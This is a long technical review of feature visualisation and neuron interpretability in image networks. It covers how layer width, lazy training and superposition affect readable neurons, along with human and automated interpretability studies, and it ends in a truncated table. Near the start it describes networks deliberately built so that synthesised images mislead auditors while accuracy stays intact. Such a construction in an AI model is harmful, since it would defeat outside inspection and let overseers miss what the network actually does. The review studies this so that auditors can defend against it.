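A synthesised image is supposed to explain how a network handles photographs, so the network should process the two in similar ways. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) first showed that this assumption can fail completely, by building networks designed to produce misleading images.

Their first construction adds a few neurons to InceptionV1. Suppose neuron F responds to feathers and neuron D to doughnuts. The researchers add a small classifier, E, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesised image. Two intermediate neurons pass on the signals from D and F, and the output of E determines which one gets through. For a photograph, a large negative input pushes the doughnut signal below zero, so the ReLU outputs zero. For a synthesised image, the same thing happens to the feather signal. A final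 neuron, A, adds the outputs of the two intermediate neurons. On photographs A behaves exactly like a feather detector, but synthesising an image for it produces a doughnut.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a classifier to tell synthesised images from photographs, and it was right on 99.49% of images it had not seen. The task is easy because the search for a synthesised image starts from noise and never passes through anything that resembles a photograph. With this classifier, they could make the synthesised image for every neuron in the last layer show the wrong picture, or even the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

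Their second construction needs no classifier, because synthesised images usually excite a neuron much more strongly than any photograph does. The researchers added a component to each neuron that stays at zero up to the highest activation natural images reached and controls the neuron's output above that. Synthesis then produced nearly the same picture for all 512 neurons in one layer of a ResNet-50, another standard image classifier, and the network's accuracy did not change. An outside auditor who relied on synthesised images could miss what such a network was doing.

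The 2019 networks were not manipulated, so the result on ordinary networks matters more here. Geirhos and colleagues took the class neurons in the last layer of an unmodified InceptionV1, whose meanings are known in advance. For each class, they compared the activations that a synthesised image caused in every earlier layer with those that photographs caused. They measured similarity with a rank correlation, rescaled so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

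The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, where the synthesised image for "cat" was about as similar to photographs of cats as to photographs of pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since a picture can show a cat with the wrong textures, but it is harder to excuse in the middle layers, which respond to parts of objects. The researchers point out that their check can expose a bad method but cannot prove a method good.

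The check would be a useful addition to the 2019 comparison. Running it at both widths, on the images for single neurons and for atlas cells, would show whether the wide networks' neurons look strange because the search took a route that no digit or photograph takes.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what anyone can infer from synthesised images. Treat a neuron as a function f that gives each image x an activation between 0 and 1. An ideal search finds the image with the lowest activation and the image with the highest, along with the two activations f_min and f_max. Call this package Φ(f). A person then uses some rule D to predict the neuron's activation on every other image. The theorem says that for any rule D and any neuron f, there is another neuron f′ with the same package, Φ(f′) = Φ(f), for which

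$$\max_x \left| f'(x) - D(\Phi(f'))(x) \right| \ \ge\ \frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}.$$

Always guessing the midpoint between the lowest and highest activations already guarantees an error no larger than this, so in the worst case the synthesised images are no better than that guess.

For example, one neuron's activation on a single pixel might rise steadily from 0 for black to 1 for white, while another's stays barely above 0 until the pixel is 99% white and then rises sharply to 1. Both neurons have the same synthesised images, black and white, but at 90% brightness the first neuron's activation is 0.9 and the second's is almost 0. A second theorem shows that the synthesised images cannot guarantee a correct answer even about whether a neuron's activation on a new image is closer to its minimum or its maximum. The results apply to neural networks in general, including trained ones, except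 for very simple functions, such as a straight line in one variable, and partly for functions known to change slowly.

This is a worst-case result, and people in the forced-choice experiments did much better than it guarantees, so real neurons are more regular than the worst case. The theorem also applies to directions as much as to neurons, because the response along a direction is another function of the image. It therefore gives no reason to trust an atlas image more than a neuron's image. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthesised images to suggest ideas, not to confirm them, and always alongside other evidence such as natural exemplars. They add that exemplars can also mislead, since others have shown how to manipulate them.

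### Methods that stay closer to real images

All of these tests used the 2017 procedure from *Feature Visualization* or something close to it, and later methods differ somewhat. MACO, a method from Fel and colleagues, fixes the strength of each frequency and needs only two random transformations, cropping and added noise, while the earlier procedure used about ten.

They repeated the covered-square test with 174 people on three networks, including a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. People who saw MACO images did significantly better than people who saw images from the 2017 procedure, whose results did not differ significantly from those of people who saw no images. The test covered only neurons in the output layer, but it suggests that some disappointing results for synthesised images are due to one procedure rather than to synthesised images in general.

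Fel and colleagues also measured how much the score falls when images are made to look more natural. With all its restraints, MACO produced images for a vision transformer that raised the chosen class score to about 5.1. Removing the cropping and then the noise raised it to 11.7, but moved the images further from real photographs on both of their measures. A researcher therefore has to trade off how strongly an image excites the network against how natural it looks. Fel and colleagues also warn that a faithful image may sometimes have to look unnatural, for instance when a network relies on a spurious pattern.

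VITAL, by Görgün and colleagues, matches the distribution of activations in reference images instead of maximising the activation. It records how the activations in several layers are distributed across positions in the reference images, then adjusts a new image until its activations have a similar distribution. For a class, the reference images are random photographs of that class, and for a neuron inside the network, they are the image patches that excite it most. VITAL also gives more weight to activations that contribute to the chosen neuron, so that grass behind an animal does not appear in the picture of a neuron that responds to its face.

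CLIP, a separate model that matches images to text, classified each image. The table gives the percentage of images for which its top-ranked class was the one the image stood for.

| Network | 2017 procedure | MACO | VITAL | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.7 | 12.9 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| DenseNet121 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 58.7 | 70.6 |
| ConvNeXt | 2.8 | 7.2 | 63.5 | 65.7 |
| ViT-L-16 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 68.2 | 64.8 |

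The network under study often misclassified the older images too. ResNet50 assigned the intended class to only 21% of the images from the 2017 procedure and 29% of the MACO images, compared with 99.9% for VITAL, although the search had maximised the score for that class. Görgün and colleagues found that the older images contained irrelevant features that pushed the network towards other answers. Fel and colleagues reported higher figures for MACO, with other classifiers recognising between 82% and 97% of the images made for a similar network. The two teams used different versions of the network and different settings, so the scores for any one method depend a good deal on how it is run.

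In a study with 58 people, VITAL also beat MACO for neurons inside the network. Participants rated how well each synthesised image matched the patches that most excited the neuron, and VITAL's images received far more high ratings. The comparison slightly favours VITAL, because the method uses patches of this kind as references.

VITAL visualises a single neuron using a target taken from the activations of real images, as the atlas did for directions in 2019. Using it to compare the neurons of a narrow and a wide network would be fairer than the original comparison. Natural-looking results would still be weak evidence that the neurons are readable, because much of the natural look would come from the reference images. The method also averages over its references, so a neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts would probably produce a blend of the two, whereas the real images that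 activate it most would show them separately.

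## Why widening a layer could make single neurons unreadable

The search that produces the images may account for part of the difference between narrow and wide networks. The rest must come from the neurons, and there are two closely related explanations. A layer could spread each feature across more neurons as it widens, or training could change the neurons of a very wide layer so little that they keep their initial random responses. Superposition, the usual explanation for neurons with several meanings, predicts instead that neurons become more readable with width, because a wider layer has more room to represent features separately.

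### Dilution

Gilboa and Gur-Ari suggested the first explanation for their MNIST result. They proposed that the wide layer spreads what it learns across all its neurons, so each neuron holds a smaller share as the layer widens. They did not quantify this, but a simple calculation shows how it could work.

Suppose that a closed loop in a handwritten digit shifts a layer's activation vector by a distance of 5, spread equally across its n neurons. Each neuron's activation then rises by 5/√n, because n shifts of that size make up a vector of length 5. Suppose also that each activation varies randomly for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 1. With 20 neurons, the loop raises each activation by 1.12, slightly more than the standard deviation of the noise. With 2,048 neurons, it raises each by 0.11, which the noise hides almost completely.

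Now take the direction v that gives every neuron the weight 1/√n. The response along v to the loop is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\cdot\frac{5}{\sqrt n} = 5,$$

and the noise along v still has a standard deviation of 1, because n independent variances of 1/n add up to 1. The loop stands out from the noise by 5 to 1 at any width.

Suppose someone has to say which of two digits contains a loop and picks the one with the higher activation. Using one neuron, they would be right 79% of the time in the narrow layer and 53% of the time in the wide layer, which is barely better than guessing. Using the direction v, they would almost never be wrong in either layer.

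An activation atlas could find such a direction. Averaging the activations of 220 images that all contain loops cuts the noise in each neuron to about 0.07, below the 0.11 that the loop contributes. In the wide layer, the average would then have a cosine of about 0.85 with v. But this works only if the atlas groups the right images together, and it groups them by the angle between their activation vectors. In the wide layer, a shared loop adds 25 to the product of two images' activation vectors, while noise makes that product vary by about 46. Many of an image's nearest neighbours would therefore be there by chance. The wide MNIST network's atlas had clean clusters for each digit, so the signal in that network was probably much stronger than 5.

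The example also depends on three assumptions. First, all the neurons share the loop. If only ten did, each of them would respond by 1.58 at any width and the others would not respond. Second, the noise does not move all the neurons up and down together. If it did, the direction v would pick up the noise along with the signal. Third, the total strength stays at 5 as the layer grows, since each neuron's response shrinks only because a fixed amount of signal is spread over more neurons.

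Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, tested something close to these assumptions. In image classifiers with up to 1,024 neurons in the last hidden layer, they kept a random group of those neurons, set the rest to zero and measured the test error without retraining, using 500 random groups of each size. Above a threshold size, about 100 neurons for CIFAR-10, the gap between the error and its best value shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the group's size, the same rate at which averaging independent measurements reduces error. Weighted sums of the neurons in one such group could also reproduce the whole layer almost perfectly, and the small remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated. This supports the idea that wide layers spread information over all their neurons, with independent noise.

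The same experiment contradicts the assumption that the total signal is fixed. Doimo and colleagues found that, above the threshold, a group of neurons from a wide network did about as well as a complete network of the same size. If a fixed signal were spread over more neurons, 128 neurons taken from a layer of 512 would carry a signal half as strong as a complete layer of 128. The extra neurons seem to add copies of the signal without weakening it in each neuron.

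Below the threshold, small groups did worse than complete small networks, so a neuron in a very narrow network probably contributes more than a neuron in a wide one. This fits the 2019 comparisons, whose narrow networks had 20 and 64 neurons. It also implies that on CIFAR-10, single neurons should stop becoming less readable once a layer has about 100 neurons, which a comparison of only two widths could not show.

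These copies appeared only when the network was trained with weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights, and had reached zero error on the training images. In one CIFAR-10 run, the full network reached that point after about 160 passes through the data. Gilboa and Gur-Ari trained for 100 passes on CIFAR-10 and 10 on MNIST, and the training settings they list do not include weight decay, so their wide layers may not have had these copies.

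### Networks that learn while their neurons stand still

The theory of very wide networks gives a reason why the total signal might stay fixed. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) call training lazy when a model behaves throughout like its linear approximation around the starting weights. The parameters hardly change, yet the model can fit its training data.

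A network with one hidden layer shows how this is possible. Its output for an input x is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\,\phi(u_i\cdot x),$$

where uᵢ holds the weights into neuron i, vᵢ is its weight in the output, φ is the non-linear function, and all the weights start as random numbers of ordinary size. Researchers call the factor 1/√n neural-tangent scaling, after the neural tangent kernel, a fixed function that describes how such a network's outputs change during training when n is infinite.

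1. Before training, the output is a sum of n terms with random signs, each of size about 1/√n. Most of them cancel, and the output has a size of about 1.
2. A training step changes uᵢ in proportion to its effect on the output, which contains the factor vᵢ/√n. The activation of neuron i therefore moves by about vᵢ/√n, multiplied by quantities that do not depend on n.
3. The output adds up these movements and weights each one by vᵢ/√n again. Neuron i contributes about vᵢ²/n, which is never negative, so the contributions do not cancel. Together they change the output by about 1.

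With 2,048 neurons, each activation moves by about 0.02 and changes the output by about 0.0005. These changes all have the same sign, so together they change the output by about as much as in a narrow network.

The learned change in the activation vector has n components of size 1/√n, so its length is about 1 at any width. As in the dilution example, the signal is spread across the neurons, but here the noise is the random activations from before training. In this regime, a single neuron in a very wide layer responds much as it did before training, so its synthesised image should resemble one from an untrained network.

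Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, proved that in the infinite-width limit, training a lazy network on one task gives no advantage over random starting weights when it moves to another. But a larger random layer preserves more of its input, so the better transfer of the wide networks in 2019 does not show that they had left the lazy regime.

### What the classifier can still read

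Gilboa and Gur-Ari noted that the lazy regime conflicts with their atlases. If activations hardly change during training, an atlas of a trained network should look like one of an untrained network, but theirs looked different. They proposed a way that interpretable features might survive even in the lazy regime.

The classifier uses at most ten directions in the last hidden layer. With 2,048 neurons, a typical activation vector has a length of about 45, so a learned change of length 1 barely affects it. But a random activation vector has a component of only about 1 along any fixed direction, so the same change is large if it lies along that direction. Learned features could therefore be easy to see within the few directions the classifier uses while being almost invisible in the layer as a whole.

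The geometry is plausible. *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks* (van Meegen and Sompolinsky, 2024) describes activations as mostly random and almost at right angles to the classifier's weights in lazy networks, but aligned with them in networks that learn features. A lazy network's classifier therefore responds to only a small part of a large activation vector.

Gilboa and Gur-Ari suggested testing the conjecture by building an atlas from activations projected onto the classifier's directions, but left this to future work. They added that these directions change during training, so the relevant space might include all the directions the classifier had used at any point. The conjecture explains how an atlas could separate cars from horses. It is less able to explain the details that made the wide atlases interesting, such as which way a horse faces, because those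 details aren't needed to compute the class scores.

### Scalings that keep neurons learning

Whether a network trains lazily depends on how its output is scaled, not only on its width. Chizat and colleagues showed that almost any model can train lazily if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough factor during training. A smaller factor has the opposite effect. Suppose the output of the one-hidden-layer network is multiplied by 1/n instead of 1/√n, and the learning rate is n times larger. A training step now moves each activation by n × vᵢ/n = vᵢ, which does not shrink with width. The output still changes by about 1, because it averages the effects of n such movements.

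Theorists call this the mean-field scaling. Yang and Hu extended it to deeper networks with a version that lets every layer learn as much as possible without the outputs growing without limit. They also proved that, within a broad family of scalings, an infinitely wide network that trains stably either learns features in this sense or behaves like a lazy network, but not both. The proof covers fully connected networks that use a smooth version of the ReLU or a similar function.

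The dilution example comes out differently in this regime. If the loop raises every neuron by 1.12 whatever the width, the total signal grows as √n:

| Width n | Lazy: signal in one neuron | Lazy: signal along v | Feature learning: signal in one neuron | Feature learning: signal along v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.12 | 5 | 1.12 | 5 |
| 64 | 0.63 | 5 | 1.12 | 8.9 |
| 2,048 | 0.11 | 5 | 1.12 | 50.6 |

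The noise is 1 throughout. A direction that combines all the neurons is still far better than any single neuron, and its advantage grows with width, but the single neuron does not get worse.

Even so, feature learning does not guarantee readable neurons. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky studied wide, fully connected networks in this regime and found that how neurons responded to classes depended on the non-linear function. With no non-linearity, every neuron responded to every class with varying strength. With an S-shaped function, neurons formed large groups, each responding to a particular pattern of classes. With the ReLU, only a small subset of neurons responded to any class.

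Most neurons in a random sample from a wide ReLU layer of that kind would have no feature to visualise. Gilboa and Gur-Ari used ReLUs, but their activations were not sparse and they saw no such subset, so the theory does not seem to describe their networks. The theory concerns weights drawn from a probability distribution over good solutions, and ordinary training can find different weights.

### Which regime the 2019 networks were in

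Gilboa and Gur-Ari used the standard parametrisation, which is the default in common software. It has no explicit factor of 1/√n and starts with smaller random weights instead. Yang and Hu showed that such a network becomes lazy in the infinite-width limit if the learning rate falls as 1/n. If the learning rate falls more slowly, the outputs grow without bound as the width increases, because the first training step changes them by roughly the learning rate times the width.

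Gilboa and Gur-Ari used a learning rate of exactly 1/n for the CIFAR-10 networks and widened all their layers together, which leads to the lazy limit. Yang and Hu estimate that one step moves a hidden activation by about the learning rate times √n, or 0.125 for the network with 64 neurons and 0.022 for the one with 2,048. The wide network's neurons would have moved almost six times less per step, so lazy training is a serious candidate explanation for the CIFAR-10 result.

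Laziness is a weaker explanation for the MNIST result. The learning rate there was 0.01 at both widths and only the last hidden layer became wider, so the learning rate times the width rose from 0.2 in the narrow network to 20 in the wide one. This puts the wide network, with its 2,048 neurons, well outside the recipe for laziness, although it is harder to say how far its neurons moved, because Yang and Hu's analysis assumes that all hidden layers widen together. The single-neuron images still became less natural. If laziness were the main cause, the effect should have been much weaker on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, but Gilboa and Gur-Ari describe the two results in similar terms.

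Gilboa and Gur-Ari's networks were also finite, and they trained for a long time. One hundred passes through 50,000 images in batches of 128 make about 39,000 steps, while the theory keeps the number of steps fixed as the width goes to infinity. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) notes that practical networks with the standard parametrisation do learn features, and suggests finite width and larger training steps as a plausible reason. The 2019 atlases are also evidence of feature learning, since a completely lazy network should not have produced them. The wide CIFAR-10 network was probably somewhere in between, having learned enough for its activations to form clusters but less per neuron than the narrow one. Comparing each activation vector before and after training would settle this with little compute, but Gilboa and Gur-Ari did not report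 that comparison.

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) came close to the missing experiment in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. They trained four-layer convolutional networks of several widths on CIFAR-10 under both scalings, which were set up to behave identically at a width of 128. Under neural-tangent scaling, wider networks trained more slowly and grouped images in a way that matched the classes less well. Under feature-learning scaling, wider networks trained slightly faster, and the results soon stopped depending on width.

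They then checked the feature-learning scaling on larger models. Residual networks trained on an enlarged version of CIFAR-10 behaved almost like the infinite limit at a width of 128. The width required was about 512 for networks trained on ImageNet and about 4,000 for a language model trained on Wikipedia text. During training, the distribution of neurons' inputs to the non-linear function changed shape in the same way at all large widths. The theory of this limit treats the neurons of a layer as independent draws from one common distribution. If that is right, a random neuron from a layer of 2,048 should be about as readable as one from a layer of 512.

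However, Vyas and colleagues did not look at what individual neurons detect. One of their main measures was the feature kernel, which multiplies two images' activations neuron by neuron and averages the products. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky point out that this average does not show how individual neurons respond. A layer in which each class activates a single neuron has the same kernel, apart from its overall size, as a layer in which each class activates half the neurons. Networks of different widths could therefore have the same kernel but differ completely in how readable their neurons are. The distributions of neuron inputs are better evidence, but two layers can have the same distribution even if only one layer's neurons respond to recognisable things.

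Repeating the 2019 comparison with feature-learning scaling would help identify the cause of the original result. If the wide networks' neurons then gave natural images, lazy training would be the likely cause. Otherwise, the cause would lie in how wide layers divide up features, or in the image search.

### More neurons, less crowding

Superposition starts from a shortage of room. Elhage and colleagues measured how much room each feature gets with a quantity they called feature dimensionality. When all the directions have the same length, its value for feature i is

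$$D_i = \frac{1}{\sum_j \cos^2\theta_{ij}},$$

with θᵢⱼ as the angle between the directions of features i and j. The sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others gets a full dimension, D = 1. In the pentagon arrangement, with five features in two dimensions, each feature's sum is 2.5 and each gets 1/2.5 = 0.4 of a dimension. The five shares add up to 2, the number of neurons.

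This total is a general limit. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, give the proven bound that the shares of all features in a layer can never add up to more than its width. They also give a lower bound on overlap. If a layer of n neurons stores d features as directions of equal length, and d is larger than n, then at least one pair must have a cosine of at least

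$$\sqrt{\frac{d-n}{n(d-1)}}.$$

If a layer of 20 neurons represents 4,000 features, each feature gets at most 0.005 of a dimension on average, and some pair must overlap by at least 0.22. With 2,048 neurons, the average share can reach 0.51 and the unavoidable overlap falls to 0.015. With 4,000, every feature could have its own neuron. So if the number of features stays fixed, widening a layer eventually removes the need for neurons to respond to several features, and single neurons should become easier to read.

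*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found that, in small networks, adding neurons to a layer without changing the number of features made individual neurons more likely to respond to a single feature, but required more computation. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with six neurons to compute the absolute values of three numbers, and each neuron handled either the positive or the negative side of one number. These results agree with *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* and conflict with the 2019 finding.

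Other bounds suggest that the wide layers of 2019 had plenty of space. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 result by Garg and colleagues on features that a fixed set of weighted sums can read, which is how a classifier reads its last hidden layer. The required width grows roughly with the square of the number of features active at once, but only with the logarithm of the total number of features. A layer 100 times as wide can therefore keep about ten times as many features active at once, or store far more features in total. Computing new features takes more neurons than storing them. Adler and Shavit proved in 2024 that, for certain families of logical functions, a layer of n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n functions. Going from 20 neurons to 2,048 still raises that limit about 4,000-fold. The features needed to sort handwritten digits into ten classes are unlikely to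 fill such a layer.

The prediction changes if the number of features grows with the layer's width. Elhage and colleagues gave their toy models far more features than the models could store, and found that doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features learned, so the number of features per dimension stayed the same. Natural images may well contain a nearly endless number of useful features, in which case neurons in wide layers would be as mixed as those in narrow layers.

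Superposition could make the neurons of a wider layer harder to read if the additional features were rarer. In another toy model, with ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented one feature when features were present at least half the time, but every feature corresponded to a pair of neurons when each was present 4% of the time or less. A wide layer that used its extra neurons for rare details might end up with fewer neurons that each represent one feature than a narrow layer that stored only common features. This is speculation about real networks, but it fits Duzgun and colleagues' evidence that wide networks learn useful features that narrow ones miss.

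A layer can also have mixed neurons when it has at least as many neurons as features. Shi and colleagues describe one way this can happen, from work by Lecomte and colleagues. Two features can by chance begin training slightly aligned with the same neuron, and a penalty that favours sparse activations can then push both of them onto it, even though other neurons are free.

The learning rate could matter as well. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, higher learning rates gave cleaner neurons and slightly lower error. The wide CIFAR-10 network of 2019 had a learning rate 32 times lower than the narrow one, so its neurons might have been more mixed for that reason alone. The MNIST networks shared one learning rate, so the learning rate cannot explain their result.

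Mixed neurons also do not produce the unrecognisable images that Gilboa and Gur-Ari reported. The synthesised images for the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 show recognisable cats and cars. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, many mixed neurons had one main feature and a few weaker ones, so their strongest activations came almost entirely from the main feature. A search for the most exciting image would probably find that feature and miss the others, making the neuron look cleaner than it is. One would expect unrecognisable images from neurons that respond weakly to a great many things, or from a search that has drifted into noise.

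## Whether neurons become less interpretable in larger networks

Dilution and lazy training predict that single neurons become harder to interpret as a layer widens, while superposition mostly predicts the reverse. Gilboa and Gur-Ari compared only two widths per dataset, on tiny images, so their result might apply only to small networks. Researchers have since tested neurons in much larger networks, but most compared published models, which differ in depth, architecture, training data and training objective as well as width. Only a few changed width and little else.

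### Nine vision models

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) asked whether larger models and datasets had made neurons easier to understand. They reused Borowski and colleagues' forced-choice task, in which people study reference images and then pick which of two photographs excites a neuron more.

The smallest of the nine models was GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters. The largest was ConvNeXt-B, a much newer convolutional network with 89 million. The others included ResNet-50, a wider version of it, the deeper DenseNet-201 and a vision transformer. Two models were trained on 400 million images instead of one million, and one ResNet-50 was trained to resist adversarial examples. The researchers tested 767 randomly chosen neurons and collected over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000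 passed their quality checks.

With natural exemplars, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest architectures scored below it. Most differences between models were not statistically significant.

With synthesised images, scores fell as the models' ImageNet accuracy rose. This resembles the 2019 pattern, but the search that produces the images may be part of the cause. Zimmermann and colleagues found that search settings tuned on GoogLeNet did not suit other networks, and that the best settings could differ even between two neurons in the same network, so they adjusted the search for each neuron. Gilboa and Gur-Ari used the same settings at both widths, which may have favoured one width.

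ResNet-50 and its wide version are the closest thing in this study to a test of width alone, because they have the same depth and training dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues found no practically relevant difference between any of the nine models, including these two. However, they designed the study to detect differences of about 10 percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller effect. The wide version only doubles the width of some layers, while the 2019 comparisons multiplied width by 32 and by about 100.

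A score of 80% also overstates how well people understood the neurons. For two of the models, the researchers drew the two photographs from the 99th and 1st percentiles of the neuron's activations instead of from the extremes. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthesised images it fell close to chance. People can often recognise what activates a neuron most without being able to predict its ordinary behaviour.

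### Correcting for guesswork

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that people can solve the forced-choice task by elimination, without any idea of what the neuron responds to. If the images that excite the neuron least all show corn, and one of the two photographs does too, the other is probably the right answer.

To measure this effect, they replaced the strongly exciting reference images with images from the middle of each neuron's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These carry almost no information about the neuron, so people should have scored 50%. Instead, 62 participants scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 46 scored 53.6% on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, both significantly above chance.

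The original scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, but ResNet-50's lead disappears once the new baselines are taken into account. Subtracting the baselines reverses the ranking, with ViT-B/32 27 points above guesswork and ResNet-50 23 points above. Measuring each gain as a share of the possible improvement above baseline gives a tie instead, because ResNet-50 achieved about 58% of its 40 available points and ViT-B/32 about 57% of its 46.4.

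Colin and colleagues ran this control on only two of the nine models, so the finding that no other model beat GoogLeNet rests on uncorrected scores. Correcting the scores for GoogLeNet or the wide ResNet-50 could change them too.

### Scoring 835 models without people

Testing every neuron in even one model with human participants would be very expensive. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program trained to match human judgements of how similar two images are. For each of the two photographs in a trial, they computed its average similarity to the strongly exciting images minus its average similarity to the weakly exciting ones. If Δ₊ is the result for the photograph that really excites the neuron and Δ₋ the result for the other, the estimated chance of a correct answer is

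$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha(\Delta_+ - \Delta_-)\big),$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and α is a constant fitted to a small share of the human data. A neuron's score is the average of p over 20 trials.

The scores correlated at 0.80 with the human results for individual neurons. Noise in the human data would limit even a perfect predictor to about 0.82. The researchers then used the score to pick the neurons in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that should be easiest and hardest to interpret, and results from 236 new participants confirmed the prediction.

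They then scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 vision models. Average scores ran from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet at the top. The most readable neurons scored about 0.95 in nearly every model, so the models differed mainly in how many very unreadable neurons they had. Some had a separate cluster of neurons scoring just above 0.5, which is close to chance. The 2019 result was more drastic, because the randomly chosen neurons in the wide layers generally gave uninterpretable images.

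More accurate models had lower average scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. Scores also fell as accuracy rose within a single network. A ResNet-50's average score jumped to about 0.93 after one pass through the training data, then declined over the remaining 99 passes. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as those for colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to recognise.

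The study also compared layers of different widths within the same network. Wider layers scored higher, as expected under superposition. For convolutional and fully connected layers, the correlation was 0.94 after the researchers sorted the layers by width into five groups and averaged each group, but averaging hides most of the variation. Across individual layers the correlation was only 0.26, so width accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores. Later layers also tended to score higher, and in many image networks they are wider, so even this weak relationship may be partly an effect of depth.

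The automated score probably has the same problem that Colin and colleagues found, because it also rises when a photograph is less similar to the weakly exciting images. A neuron with very distinctive weakly exciting images could score well even if its strongly exciting images had nothing obvious in common.

### Vision transformers of the same width

Colin and colleagues designed a test that people cannot solve by elimination, and used it to compare six vision transformers. They studied directions instead of neurons, because a neuron that responds to several things would make the comparison harder to interpret. They found the directions by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each model's last layer. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large set. These directions are usually called features.

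Participants saw a synthesised image for a feature, nine photographs that strongly excited it and heatmaps showing where it responded in each photograph. In one task they clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. Chance-level clicking gives a localisability score of 50. In the other task they described the feature in their own words. A separate model scored how well the description fitted the photographs, with a chance level of 0.19, and another measured how closely people's descriptions agreed. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

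| Model | Training | Layer width | Localisability | Fit of description | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labelled images | 384 | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | labelled images | 768 | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | unlabelled images | 768 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | unlabelled images | 768 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | images with text | 768 | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
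| SigLIP | images with text | 768 | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |

The last four are foundation models, which learn from very large datasets so that people can adapt them to many tasks. All four scored below ViT-B on all three measures. Since the five larger models have the same width, the 15-point spread in localisability must come from something other than width, most likely the training objective or the data.

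People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although that model had the lowest localisability and agreement. People can therefore think they understand a picture when they don't, which is another reason for caution about the visual judgements of 2019.

The best predictor of the scores was locality, how tightly a feature's response concentrates on one part of the image. Its correlation was 0.91 with localisability, 0.99 with the fit of descriptions and 0.82 with agreement. Colin and colleagues suggest that people have something definite to look at when a response is concentrated, but have to guess what several large regions have in common when it is diffuse. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored almost 9 points higher on localisability than DINOv2.

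By contrast, none of the correlations with performance on image classification or on outlining objects was statistically significant. Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent, but six models are too few to support that conclusion. The correlations with both tasks were negative, between −0.48 and −0.77, and in such a small sample only a very strong correlation could reach significance. The 835-model comparison did find that more accurate classifiers had less readable neurons.

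Comparing ViT-S with ViT-B nearly isolates the effect of width, since both have 12 layers and learned from labelled images. Doubling the width raised localisability by almost 6 points and agreement slightly, and left the fit of descriptions unchanged. But the larger model also had twice as many SAE features, and Colin and colleagues selected the features that mattered most to each model's decisions. The result shows that important directions remain interpretable in a wider layer, but not whether randomly chosen neurons do.

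### Changing width and little else

A better test is to train several versions of one network at different widths. *Network Dissection* (2017) made an early attempt with AlexNet, an older image classifier, removing its fully connected layers and widening its last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 neurons. It counted how many neurons in a layer matched concepts on a fixed list, using images in which people had marked where each concept appears. The wider layer had more neurons that matched a concept, and they matched more distinct concepts.

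Tripling the number of neurons would probably produce more matches even if the share of readable neurons stayed the same, so the number of matches alone doesn't show whether a typical neuron became more or less readable. In a longer version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), widening the layer further to 1,024 and 2,048 neurons did not significantly increase the number of distinct concepts. The extra neurons may have duplicated existing detectors, like the redundant copies Doimo and colleagues found. They may also have responded to things that weren't on the list.

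*Frivolous Units* (2019) comes closest to repeating Gilboa and Gur-Ari's comparison using a numerical measure instead of visual judgement. It measured the total variation of synthesised images (how much neighbouring pixels differ) and treated smoother images as more interpretable. Width affected total variation, but not in the same direction in every layer, which counts against a general rule that neurons in wider layers give worse images. Total variation is a crude measure, though, since a smooth image can still show nothing recognisable.

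The cleanest comparison of network widths comes from language models. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small five-layer models on children's stories, using the same random seed and order of training data each time. A transformer passes a vector of fixed length from layer to layer, and each layer has a block of neurons that takes in this vector and adds to it. The models all used a vector of 256 numbers and differed only in the number of neurons in each block.

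For each of 100 random neurons per model, a larger language model read the passages that excited the neuron most and described what they had in common. It then used only the description to sort 20 other passages into those that excited the neuron and those that did not. The neuron's score was the share of passages sorted correctly, which would be about half by guessing.

| Neurons per layer | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
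|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
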